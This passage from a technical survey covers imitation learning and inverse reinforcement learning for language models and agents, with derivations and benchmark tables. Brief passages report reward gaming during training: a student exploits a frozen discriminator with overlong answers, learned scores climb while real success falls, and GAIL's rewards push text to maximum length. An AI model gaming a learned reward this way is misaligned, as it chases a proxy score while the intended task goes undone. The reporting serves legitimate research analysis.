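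A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries nearly as well as one of the same size, which supports this explanation. If the explanation is right, the advantage should also vanish when checking a summary is as hard as writing one. When Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, on-policy training improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. It brought no improvement when the reward was the overlap with a particular reference summary.

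Neither test is decisive. Two-word summaries leave any method less room for improvement. When the reference summary is the standard, a reward model has no access to the reference for a new post, so it may have failed simply because its scores were poor. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

In imitation from demonstrations, the discriminator takes the place of the reward model. On this account, adversarial training should help most when demonstrations are scarce and good texts are hard to write but can be separated from bad ones by a simple test. With unlimited demonstrations, the advantage should disappear, because the data alone would determine the policy. Swamy and colleagues also predict a larger advantage on tasks that require longer planning, such as agent tasks that span many turns.

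### Agents that use tools

An agent that calls tools no longer controls everything in its context. When it searches a folder, runs a program or clicks a link, the environment returns a result. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) writes the probability of such an episode as a product over the agent's tokens only. The observation tokens enter the context, but the policy assigns them no probability.

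*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) describes an agent's text generation as a decision process on two levels. Within a turn, each token is an action, and the transition appends it to the text so far. Between turns, the whole message is one action, and the transition is unknown and may be random. A program can search ahead through possible continuations of a mathematical derivation, but an agent can't search ahead across turns in the same way because it can't list the pages a website might return.

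The chain rule still applies after this change. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio of expert to learner probabilities, and the history still records everything, so cloning still minimizes the KL divergence between distributions over whole episodes. Matching prefixes in the same KL direction still only reweights cloning's losses. But rollouts can now provide information that the demonstrations don't. An agent that edits the wrong file may get an error message that appears in no demonstration and that it couldn't have computed from them, so the argument that on-policy samples are redundant no longer applies.

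Choudhury applied inverse reinforcement learning in this setting. The method, InversePRM, plays the usual game between a reward and a policy, but it writes the reward as a difference of action values:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the current policy's action there. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and add its transitions to those of all earlier policies.
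2. Train Q so that this difference separates the expert's transitions from the learners'.
3. Train the policy to choose messages with a high Q, while keeping it close to the previous policy.

Choudhury tested the method in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has at most 30 actions to complete a household task, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A three-billion-parameter model learned from 10,000 demonstrations by a larger model. Choudhury compared the method with supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations and with AgentPRM, which learns from whether the task succeeded rather than from the expert demonstrations. The results are for unfamiliar games.

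| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 91.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.4% |
| InversePRM, one round | 82.8% |
| InversePRM, two rounds | 86.6% |
| AgentPRM, one round | 73.9% |
| AgentPRM, two rounds | 85.8% |

InversePRM closed most of the gap to the expert without seeing the true reward. Choudhury attributes this to practice in the environment, where the learner can correct mistakes that the demonstrations don't cover. The demonstrations probably helped the agent explore, since InversePRM was well ahead of AgentPRM after one round. By the second round, practice with a reward for success (AgentPRM) had achieved about as much as practice with an inferred reward (InversePRM).

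The agent also remained weak on tasks involving two objects, where it succeeded 64.7% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the expert. Learned scores of this kind can be unreliable. When Choudhury trained AgentPRM's scoring model on relatively few rollouts, the scores kept rising during policy training while actual success fell from 82% to 70%.

Adversarial work on such agents still seems rare. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) lists recent adversarial training of language models for distillation and theorem proving, and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) applies it to question answering. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) includes a tool-use experiment in which each of five demonstrators can use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. But the learner writes the whole chain of calls with a placeholder for each intermediate result, so the task has no unknown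 transitions. Scoring methods are also only beginning to account for unknown transitions. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that earlier methods for scoring reasoning steps assume deterministic text without interaction, and derives a score for random environments.

More of the recent work on agents relies on querying the expert, which is practical when the expert is itself a model. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained agents to fix problems in real software projects. At each turn, a random draw determines whether the student or the expert acts, and the expert acts less often as training proceeds. As in the original DAgger, the student then trains on the expert's choice of action in every state visited.

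On SWE-bench Verified, a test set of real software issues, students with four and eight billion parameters trained with Li and colleagues' method solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems. The next best method, on-policy distillation, where only the student acts, solved 23.4% and 26.2%. Supervised fine-tuning on successful teacher episodes and reinforcement learning on test results did worse. Li and colleagues explain that a weak student's own attempts often fail early, while the teacher's turns keep the episode productive. Their method needs only the teacher's text, not its token probabilities. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) pursues a similar idea for software agents.

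Other methods contrast the expert's action with the learner's without executing the learner's action. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a model an expert action and one of the model's own alternatives in random order, and rewards it for picking the expert's. Across three benchmarks, this improved results by an average of 5.85 percentage points over imitation alone. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) trains the policy to prefer the expert's action to one sampled from the student, and reports gains over imitation for small agents.

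These comparisons are made in the expert's states, so the model learns which of its likely actions are wrong there but not what to do after taking one. InversePRM addresses that problem with an inferred reward, and the DAgger-style method does so with a teacher. Choudhury didn't test against DAgger, and Li and colleagues didn't test against inverse reinforcement learning, so it isn't known which method learns more from the same amount of practice.

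## Text GANs and offline inverse reinforcement learning for language models

Researchers applied distribution matching to plain text before they applied it to agents. They borrowed the generative adversarial network (GAN) from image generation. In an image GAN, the generator outputs a grid of pixel values. The discriminator's gradient shows how to change each value slightly to make the image look more real, and the chain rule converts this into a gradient for the generator's parameters.

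Text breaks the chain of derivatives because each token is chosen from a discrete list. A small change in the parameters shifts the token probabilities but usually leaves the sampled token unchanged, so the derivative of the sample is zero almost everywhere. Slightly changing the token itself doesn't help either, because the vocabulary probably doesn't contain the resulting token.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, avoided this problem by treating the generator as a policy and the discriminator's output D(x) for a text x as its reward. The policy gradient,

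∇J(π) = E_π[D(x) · ∇ log P_π(x)],

requires only the discriminator's score and not its gradient. Their discriminator could score only finished texts, so to value a token in the middle, they let the generator complete the text several times from that point and averaged the scores. With 20 tokens and 16 completions for each unfinished prefix, this takes 304 completions for a single training text. Yu and colleagues also trained the generator by cloning before the adversarial phase began.

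### Quality against diversity

Several variants of SeqGAN followed, and nearly all of their papers measured only the quality of the generated text. Caccia et al. (2018) pointed out in *Language GANs Falling Short* that a model can score perfectly on such a test by repeating one good sentence. Any language model can also trade diversity for quality without further training by sampling at a lower temperature α, which raises each token's probability p to the power 1/α and renormalizes. At α = 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06.

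One standard test used training texts generated by a small random network, called the oracle. Since the oracle's probabilities are known, the log loss of a generated text under the oracle measures its quality exactly. Caccia and colleagues compared published scores with those of a cloned model at three temperatures.

| Model | Log loss under the oracle (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Cloning, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
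| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning (2018) | 6.91 |
| Cloning, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Cloning, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The cloned model gets the best score when it writes the same text over and over, so the test can't show which method is better. Caccia and colleagues instead sampled from each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. They also built their own GAN by combining improvements from earlier papers, and tried 300 configurations of it but only 50 for cloning. Cloning gave better quality than the GANs at every level of diversity, both on the oracle's texts and on news sentences. Cooperative training, which avoids reinforcement learning, equaled cloning on the oracle's texts but did worse on real ones.

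The table gives some of the scores for news. BLEU-5 measures how many short word sequences in a model's output also occur in real text. Self-BLEU-5 measures how many also occur in the model's other outputs, so a high value means the outputs repeat each other.

| Source of the text | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
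| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Cloning, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Cloning beats LeakGAN on both measures. SeqGAN is more diverse than cloning at this temperature, so comparing them requires the whole curve.

The best GANs in the search used the smallest learning rate and a lot of pretraining, which kept them close to the cloned model. Caccia and colleagues also found that the generator's entropy fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Some of the reported gains in quality may therefore have come from an effect much like lowering the sampling temperature.

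BLEU is a poor measure of quality. When Caccia and colleagues adjusted the temperature until a cloned model had the same BLEU score as real news, its sentences were often incoherent. But cloning also outperformed GANs when they used language models to judge quality and diversity.

They concluded that exposure bias, the usual name for compounding errors in text generation, mattered less than the difficulty of training GANs on text. The conclusion is sound for these tasks, but the news sentences were at most 50 tokens long. The experiment didn't test sequences of thousands of tokens, where compounding errors should matter more.

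### Adversarial training without cloning

In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) trained a text GAN without pretraining by cloning. Their discriminator scored every prefix, so the generator received a reward for each token instead of one at the end. They also needed to use large batches, which reduce the noise in the policy gradient, and to regularize the discriminator.

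The resulting model, ScratchGAN, was comparable to cloning on several measures of quality and diversity. On held-out news, however, its perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss per word) was 154, compared with 42 for cloning. This is an extra log loss of 1.3 per word, so ScratchGAN gave real sentences a far lower probability than cloning did. The same paper gives another reason to distrust BLEU. A model that predicts each word from only the previous four scored 20.67 on BLEU-5, almost the same as real text at 20.73, although its samples were very poor.

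De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also point out that cloning is a special case of the policy gradient. If the reward for a text is P_E(x)/P_π(x), then

Σ_x P_π(x) · [P_E(x)/P_π(x)] · ∇ log P_π(x) = Σ_x P_E(x) · ∇ log P_π(x),

which is the gradient that cloning follows. A learned discriminator can improve on this only if it generalizes, giving useful scores to texts that aren't in the recordings.

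TextGAIL, by Wu, Li and Yu (2021), adapted GAIL to text. According to Wulfmeier and colleagues, it improved on cloning, but it also began with a warm-up on the cloning loss. Researchers have since returned to adversarial training with stronger pretrained models and newer reinforcement learning methods. Others kept the goal of matching occupancies but removed the discriminator.

### IQ-Learn: one function for reward and policy

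Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from the same objective as GAIL:

max_r { E_{d_E}[r] − max_π (E_{d_π}[r] + H(π)) − ψ(r) }.

IQ-Learn (inverse soft Q-learning) removes the costly inner maximum over policies by searching over action values instead of rewards.

1. For a given reward, define the soft action value Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state and V(s) = log Σ_a e^{Q(s, a)}. "Soft" means that the values include the entropy bonus.
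2. The best policy for this reward is π(a | s) = e^{Q(s, a) − V(s)}. Its average reward plus entropy, the value of the inner maximum, is (1 − γ) E[V(s_0)], where s_0 is the starting state.
3. The definition also works in reverse. Any function Q is the soft action value for exactly one reward, r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]. The learner can therefore choose Q freely and read off both the reward and its best policy.
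4. The objective becomes max_Q { E_{d_E}[Q(s, a) − γV(s′)] − (1 − γ) E[V(s_0)] − ψ(r) }, with no policy left to optimize.
5. By the telescoping argument used for ValueDICE, (1 − γ) E[V(s_0)] = E_{d_E}[V(s) − γV(s′)]. After this substitution, the terms in V(s′) cancel and E_{d_E}[Q(s, a) − V(s)] remains. By step 2, this equals E_{d_E}[log π(a | s)].

Apart from the penalty ψ, the result is the log-likelihood that cloning maximizes. Garg and colleagues penalize the average squared reward on the expert's data, which corresponds to the χ² divergence between occupancies. Every term is then an average over recorded transitions, so the method can learn from demonstrations alone.

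Their online version, which also uses the learner's own experience, came close to the expert on five simulated locomotion tasks with a single demonstration. On Humanoid it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL.

### Log loss with a temporal-difference penalty

Wulfmeier and colleagues rewrote the offline objective for language models by replacing Q(s, a) with V(s) + log π(a | s). The learner minimizes

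E_{d_E}[ −log π(a | s) + λ · (V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s′))² ].

The first term is the log loss. The second penalizes the size of the implied reward, which here is a temporal difference that compares values one step apart. With λ = 0 the method is ordinary cloning, and increasing λ moves it toward inverse reinforcement learning.

A language model needs no extra network to compute V. Its last layer gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Wulfmeier and colleagues treat the logits as Q, so V is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. Adding the same constant to every logit in a state changes V but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

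Because of this freedom, the penalty has no effect in the idealized case where each prompt has only one demonstrated answer and the model can adjust V separately for every prefix. Working backward from the end of each answer, the model can set V so that every implied reward is zero, without changing any probability. Any benefit from the penalty must therefore come from the network's inability to adjust V independently for each prefix.

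If a prompt has several demonstrated answers, the penalty does affect the policy. With γ = 1 and a value of zero at the end, the implied rewards along an answer x add up to V(s_0) + log P_π(x). These rewards can be zero for all the demonstrated answers only if the model gives each answer the same probability. The penalty therefore discourages the model from concentrating on a few of them.

### Experiments on T5 and PaLM 2

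Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of T5 and a small PaLM 2 model, with 250 million to 3 billion parameters. All the models worked on grade-school math problems (GSM8K). The T5 models also summarized news articles (XSUM), while the PaLM 2 model summarized Reddit posts (TLDR) and translated from English to German (WMT22).

On T5, IQ-Learn improved task performance slightly over cloning, most clearly in mathematics, and had a larger gain in diversity, as measured by Self-BLEU. On PaLM 2, it did better than cloning on all three tasks at low sampling temperatures. Where accuracy was lower, cloning sometimes balanced performance and diversity equally well.

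For translation, they varied the strength of the penalty and trained only on the demonstrations.

| λ | BLEU on development data | BLEU on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cloning) | 26.92 | 32.34 |
| 0.05 | 29.14 | 34.84 |
| 0.1 | 28.93 | 34.51 |
| 0.5 | 29.20 | 34.63 |
| 0.7 | 28.89 | 35.68 |
| 1.0 | 28.92 | 33.69 |

Choosing λ on the development data gives λ = 0.5, which yields a test gain of 2.3 points. Setting λ to 0.05 yields nearly all of that gain, and the differences among the larger values follow no clear pattern. These differences may be noise, since Wulfmeier and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs for this table.

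The offline method trains on the same data as cloning, so the data can't explain its gain. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the gain to training that accounts for each token's effect on later ones. Regularization is another possible explanation, as in the dispute over ValueDICE. On small subsets of XSUM, cloning overfitted badly and IQ-Learn did not. Adding an entropy bonus to cloning gave no similar protection, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation but doesn't rule out other regularizers such as weight decay.

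Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested a version of IQ-Learn that included the model's own texts in training. On GSM8K with the smallest T5 model, this hardly changed accuracy but made the answers more diverse. They explain the small difference with a toy task in which an agent sometimes slips off its path. When the agent could return to the path, training on its own attempts improved the success rate by more than 11%. The difference was much smaller when it could not return, as in text, where tokens are permanent.

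The online version did produce more informative rewards. On Reddit summaries, the total implied reward of a generated text had a rank correlation of 0.64 with ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. The correlation was 0.43 with BLEU for translation, but only 0.17 with correctness for mathematics, perhaps because correctness depends on the final number rather than most of the text. Log probabilities from cloning had almost no correlation with any of these measures.

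### Cost and stability

The main practical argument for the offline version is its cost. Wulfmeier and colleagues measured the time for one training update, in milliseconds.

| Operation | T5 base | T5 large | T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| Offline IQ-Learn update | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL update, without sampling | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Sampling a batch of texts | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

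Offline IQ-Learn takes 4% to 44% longer to train than cloning. Sampling a new batch for every update roughly triples the training time on the largest model, not counting the extra networks that GAIL uses.

IQ-Learn and GAIL both began with a warm-up on the cloning loss. IQ-Learn needed only a short warm-up, and its objective keeps the cloning term afterward. GAIL needed a T5 model already trained by cloning, so that the generated texts resembled the demonstrations from the start, and it was very difficult to stabilize on PaLM 2.

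Wulfmeier and colleagues trace part of GAIL's trouble to the end-of-text token, which lets the model decide when an episode ends. If the discriminator's rewards are negative, the model can avoid them by stopping at once. Positive rewards create a bias toward long episodes, which helped GAIL keep robots upright but is harmful in text generation. On XSUM, the model often wrote until it reached the maximum length. Adding the cloning loss throughout training improved GAIL considerably on XSUM, though this wasn't necessary on GSM8K.

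### Giving the model a backspace key

If practice is less useful because tokens are permanent, a model that can delete them should learn more from it. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) adds a backspace action that removes the last token. A model that writes "a", then "b", then backspaces is back in the state "a", with no record of the "b". The model already stores intermediate results for each prefix during generation, so returning to an earlier prefix takes almost no extra computation.

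Ordinary text contains no backspaces, so Cundy and Ermon inserted wrong tokens into the demonstrations at random, each followed by a backspace. They then trained the model with a version of IQ-Learn that uses the χ² divergence to compare the demonstrations with an equal mixture of demonstrations and model-generated texts. This divergence never exceeds 1, even if the model generates text that never occurs in the data. Without a backspace, the KL version of their objective reduces to cloning with discounted weights on later tokens, the same reweighting derived in the previous section.

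They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on web text and compared its continuations with those of other methods by MAUVE score, which measures how closely the distribution of generated text resembles that of human text.

| Training method | MAUVE (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 6.99 |
| Cloning with backspace | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 7.02 |
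| Cloning with a penalty on repetition | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 7.10 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 7.13 |

The backspace alone did not help, so the gain in MAUVE depends on the new training objective. SequenceMatch has the highest perplexity because it doesn't optimize log loss alone. Its advantage over the repetition penalty is within the uncertainty, although such a penalty makes little sense for tasks such as arithmetic.

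With 5,000 training questions, SequenceMatch was more accurate than cloning on addition and subtraction in different number bases. Without inserted errors, the gain was small because the model had no examples of the backspace to learn from. Accuracy was 85–90% with the χ² divergence but only 60% with the Jensen–Shannon divergence that GAIL uses. On multiplication, accuracy rose from 49% to between 53% and 56%. There was also a gain on an English–French translation task, but with a wide margin of error.

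When Cundy and Ermon began the model's answers to four test questions with random wrong digits, it deleted them every time but didn't always reach the right answer. Random digits are easy to recognize as errors, so the experiments don't establish how often the model deletes its own plausible mistakes, which matter more in practice.

SequenceMatch also relied heavily on cloning. Training began with 1,000 steps of pure cloning for web text and 10,000 for arithmetic, and the cloning loss kept a weight of 0.2 until the end of training. Even with reused samples, a training step on 1,024-token texts took about five times as long as a cloning step.

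### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse Q-learning

Setting λ = 0 in the formula of Wulfmeier and colleagues turns inverse reinforcement learning into cloning. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, read this result in the other direction. If supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning with γ = 1 and no penalty, then a fine-tuned model should already contain a reward for each token. From its logits,

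log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

When we add these terms over a text, the values V cancel except at the prompt, where V is the same for every answer. Using log π as the reward therefore ranks the answers to a prompt exactly as r does.

This reward has an obvious defect. Log probabilities are never positive, so each additional token can only lower the total, and the model learns to write short answers. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log probability under an earlier checkpoint, saved halfway through fine-tuning:

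r̂(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s).

A token gets a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more probable. Their method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, then runs the basic policy-gradient algorithm on the model's own answers, crediting each token with the sum of the rewards from that token on. In one example, changing a multiplier in a correct solution from 1.2 to 2.2 gave the wrong digit a low reward, while most other tokens kept theirs.

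They trained four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations and reused the same prompts for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o compared the new model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model on three sets of instructions. The table gives the new model's win rate on two of them, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, counting ties as half a win.

| Model | AlpacaEval, full method | AlpacaEval, no checkpoint | Arena-Hard, full method | Arena-Hard, no checkpoint |
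|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6 | 49.8 | 62.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.3 | 46.6 | 55.2 | 44.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.0 | 44.5 | 60.7 | 40.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7 | 50.6 | 58.9 | 48.1 |

The full method improved every model without new demonstrations or human preferences. On most tests it also did better than two other methods that learn only from demonstrations, including SPIN. Giving the whole reward at the end of the answer worked nearly as well for Gemma but failed for Mistral, where the win rate on AlpacaEval was 46.6%.

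These results don't follow from the equivalence. When Li and colleagues used the log probabilities alone, which is the reward derived in the theory, the new model was usually worse than the fine-tuned one. The improvement depends on subtracting the checkpoint's log probabilities, a step that isn't part of the proof. This may work because reinforcement learning then pushes the model further in the direction that fine-tuning was already taking it.

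The weak result without the checkpoint is unsurprising because, as the previous section showed, a policy is already optimal for its own log probabilities under an entropy bonus. This reward therefore contains no information that the policy lacks. Without the bonus, the optimal policy always writes the single most probable answer. The equivalence also does not determine the expert's reward, because the log loss is the same for any V.

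Li and colleagues prove that the error in an inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the policy's occupancy. But that proof requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, and the equivalence with fine-tuning does not, so the guarantee doesn't cover the reward they extract. They also prove that gains under r̂ carry over to the true reward, minus up to 2T times the largest error in r̂ on any token. With T = 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, that is a possible loss of 20 units.

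Errors in r̂ are also most likely where they would do the most harm, on prefixes that the learner wrote, including those that follow its mistakes. Both the fine-tuned model and its checkpoint were trained only on prefixes that the expert wrote, but during reinforcement learning they have to score the learner's.

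## Discriminators and feature matching for large language models

A discriminator can avoid the weakness of Li and colleagues' reward if it keeps training on the learner's latest answers. SeqGAN already worked this way, but recent methods start from much stronger pretrained models. Most use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each prompt, then makes those with above-average reward for the group more likely and those with below-average reward less likely.

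### Learning from a closed teacher's text

Companies often offer their best models only through an interface that returns text. Someone training a smaller model (the student) to imitate one of these models (the teacher) can't use the teacher's token probabilities, so they usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes generative adversarial distillation (GAD) as an alternative.

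GAD's discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output that gives a whole answer y the score D(y). For a teacher answer y_T and a student answer y_S to the same prompt, its loss is

−log σ(D(y_T) − D(y_S)).

This is the log loss of the preference model introduced earlier, with the same σ and the teacher's answer always preferred. The student's reward is D(y_S).

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, derive what the best discriminator learns. Fix a prompt, and let p_T(y) and q(y) be the probabilities that teacher and student give to answer y. For two answers y and y′ whose scores differ by d = D(y) − D(y′), the expected loss contains

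p_T(y) q(y′) · log(1 + e^(−d)) + p_T(y′) q(y) · log(1 + e^d).

The derivative is zero when e^d = p_T(y) q(y′) / [p_T(y′) q(y)]. All pairs satisfy this condition if

D(y) = log [p_T(y) / q(y)] + constant.

The student's average reward is then −KL(q ‖ p_T) plus a constant, so GAD reduces the reverse KL divergence, while fine-tuning reduces the forward one. As in the earlier example of the driver and the tree, the difference matters when the student can't copy everything the teacher does. Chi and colleagues illustrated this with a teacher distribution with several peaks and a student limited to one. Fine-tuning spread the student's probability over all the peaks, while GAD concentrated it on the peaks it could reach.

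They then trained five students on GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from real chats. Every method ran for three passes over the data. GAD's first pass was a warm-up that fine-tuned the student in the ordinary way and began training the discriminator. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt and rated it alongside the student's answer. A score of 50 means equal ratings.

| Student | Score before training | Score, fine-tuned | Score, GAD | Tokens per answer, fine-tuned | Tokens per answer, GAD |
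|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

The teacher scored 51.7. GAD beat fine-tuning by 0.5 to 1.6 points on these prompts and by an average of 1.1 to 1.9 points on three sets of prompts from other sources. Fine-tuning hardly helped the Qwen models on those three sets. Human raters also preferred GAD's answers in most comparisons.

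Differences in answer length make these gains harder to interpret. The teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens. Fine-tuning reproduced that length closely, but GAD's answers were 13% to 33% longer, even though GAD is meant to match the teacher's distribution. The instructions to GPT-4o included level of detail as a criterion, so some of the gain may simply reflect longer answers.

GAD also depends on keeping the student and discriminator in balance. Without the student's warm-up, the 7B model's score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, and without the discriminator's warm-up it fell to 49.0, slightly below fine-tuning. A larger discriminator didn't help. With the classification loss that GAIL uses, the 3B student scored only 0.4 points above fine-tuning. When Chi and colleagues trained the discriminator first and then froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, producing answers of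 up to 1,300 tokens.

### A reward that changes with the student

The formula for D also shows why this training can be unstable. The student's distribution q appears in the reward, so the reward changes after every update. If the student stops making a mistake for a while, the discriminator no longer trains on it and may fail to penalize the mistake when it returns.

Ma and colleagues therefore keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, about 16 steps' worth, and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still trains only on fresh answers. In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. If the discriminator trains only on fresh answers, the reward for A exceeds the reward for B by log 16 ≈ 2.77. If the pool contains A and B equally often, the discriminator compares the teacher with a mixture of 35%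 A and 65% B, and the difference shrinks to 2.01.

The pool also introduces a bias. Suppose the student now matches the teacher exactly while the pool is still evenly split. The mixture is 65% A and 35% B, so the reward still favors A by 0.77 and pushes the student to choose A more often than the teacher does. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate if this bias is small compared with the noise the pool removes. Since the pool holds only recent answers, the bias should fade as the student changes less.

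They tested the method on GPT-5-Chat's answers with two students, three judges and four sets of prompts. The table shows scores averaged over the prompt sets. The judges use different scales, so only scores from the same judge are comparable.

| Student | Judge | Before training | Fine-tuned | GAD | GAD with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
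| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool improved on GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average and scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set. The table also provides a second team's comparison of GAD with fine-tuning. GAD scored higher each time, but by as little as 0.1 points for the Qwen student under one judge. Ma and colleagues report no answer lengths, so length may have influenced these judges too.

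They did measure how often the discriminator could pick out the teacher's answer over a fresh student answer. During training, it was right 89% of the time with GAD and 90% with the pool. The pool made this accuracy steadier, with one drop below chance instead of six.

With 90% accuracy, the discriminator could still easily recognize the students' answers. If the total variation distance between teacher and student answers is v, no discriminator can be right more than 1 − (1 − v)²/2 of the time, so v must average at least 0.55. The distance could be smaller if the discriminator memorized some teacher answers during the warm-up. At a distance of 0.55, the bound on lost reward allows a loss of more than half the possible total. The students' improvement is therefore not evidence that they matched the teacher's distribution.

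### Judging answers that require reasoning

A discriminator for chat can rely on style, but to judge answers to a hard mathematical problem, it may have to work out which one is right. *Escaping the Verifier* presents RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), a method for such problems in which the discriminator, called the critic, also reasons before it decides.

The demonstrations contain questions and expert answers but no reasoning. The learner writes a chain of reasoning z and then an answer a, so its probability of giving the expert's answer is a sum over every possible z. This sum has too many terms to compute, which rules out ordinary cloning of the answer for a model that reasons first.

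RARO's theory starts from a reward r(a) for answers to a given question. The policy that maximizes this reward, minus β times its KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref, gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(a) · e^{r(a)/β}. If the reward has parameters φ, the log probability of the expert's answers under this policy has the gradient

(1/β) · (E_expert[∇_φ r(a)] − E_policy[∇_φ r(a)]).

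This is the maximum-entropy gradient again, generalized to rewards that can be nonlinear in the features. Following it raises the reward of the expert's answers and lowers the reward of the learner's. If r(a) is the probability that the critic labels a as the expert's, following the gradient is the same as rewarding the critic for correct labels.

In practice, the critic compares an expert's answer with the learner's and either chooses one or declares a tie. It earns 1 for choosing the expert's answer and, in the mathematical tasks, 0.55 for a tie, so a tie is its best choice unless it is at least 55% sure which answer is the expert's. The learner earns 1 if the critic chooses its answer and 0.6 for a tie. One language model plays both roles, and half of the critic's comparisons come from a record of past answers. The derivation above doesn't cover pairs and ties, which RARO adds to make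 training stable.

RARO was tested on three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four given numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a broad collection of mathematical problems. In the poetry task, the model writes a poem from a short description, and GPT-5 compares it with the original human poem. All the models tested are from the Qwen2.5 family, and the figures are percentages.

| Task | Model size | Before training | SFT | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
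|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, accuracy | 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, wins against human poems | 1.5B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 7.8 | – |
| Poetry, wins against human poems | 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

RARO did much better than supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. But fine-tuning on answers alone teaches a model to skip its reasoning, which probably explains why it made the two larger models slightly worse on DeepMath. In a fairer comparison, the untrained model first wrote an explanation for each expert answer and was then fine-tuned on both. This raised the 7B model to 48.6% on DeepMath, still 8.9 points below RARO. The same method reached only 12.5% on Countdown.

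On DeepMath the expert's text is just a final answer, such as an equation. If the learner reaches the same answer, the critic can't tell the two apart and should output a tie, so it works partly as an answer checker. This makes the result less surprising, since the data contain what a verifier would need. The same explanation doesn't apply to the poetry result, though training there was less stable and the rewards oscillated.

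RARO was also tested on DeepMath with each component removed in turn, using the 1.5B model. Each result has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for learner and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason | 35.9% |
| No record of past answers | 35.4% |

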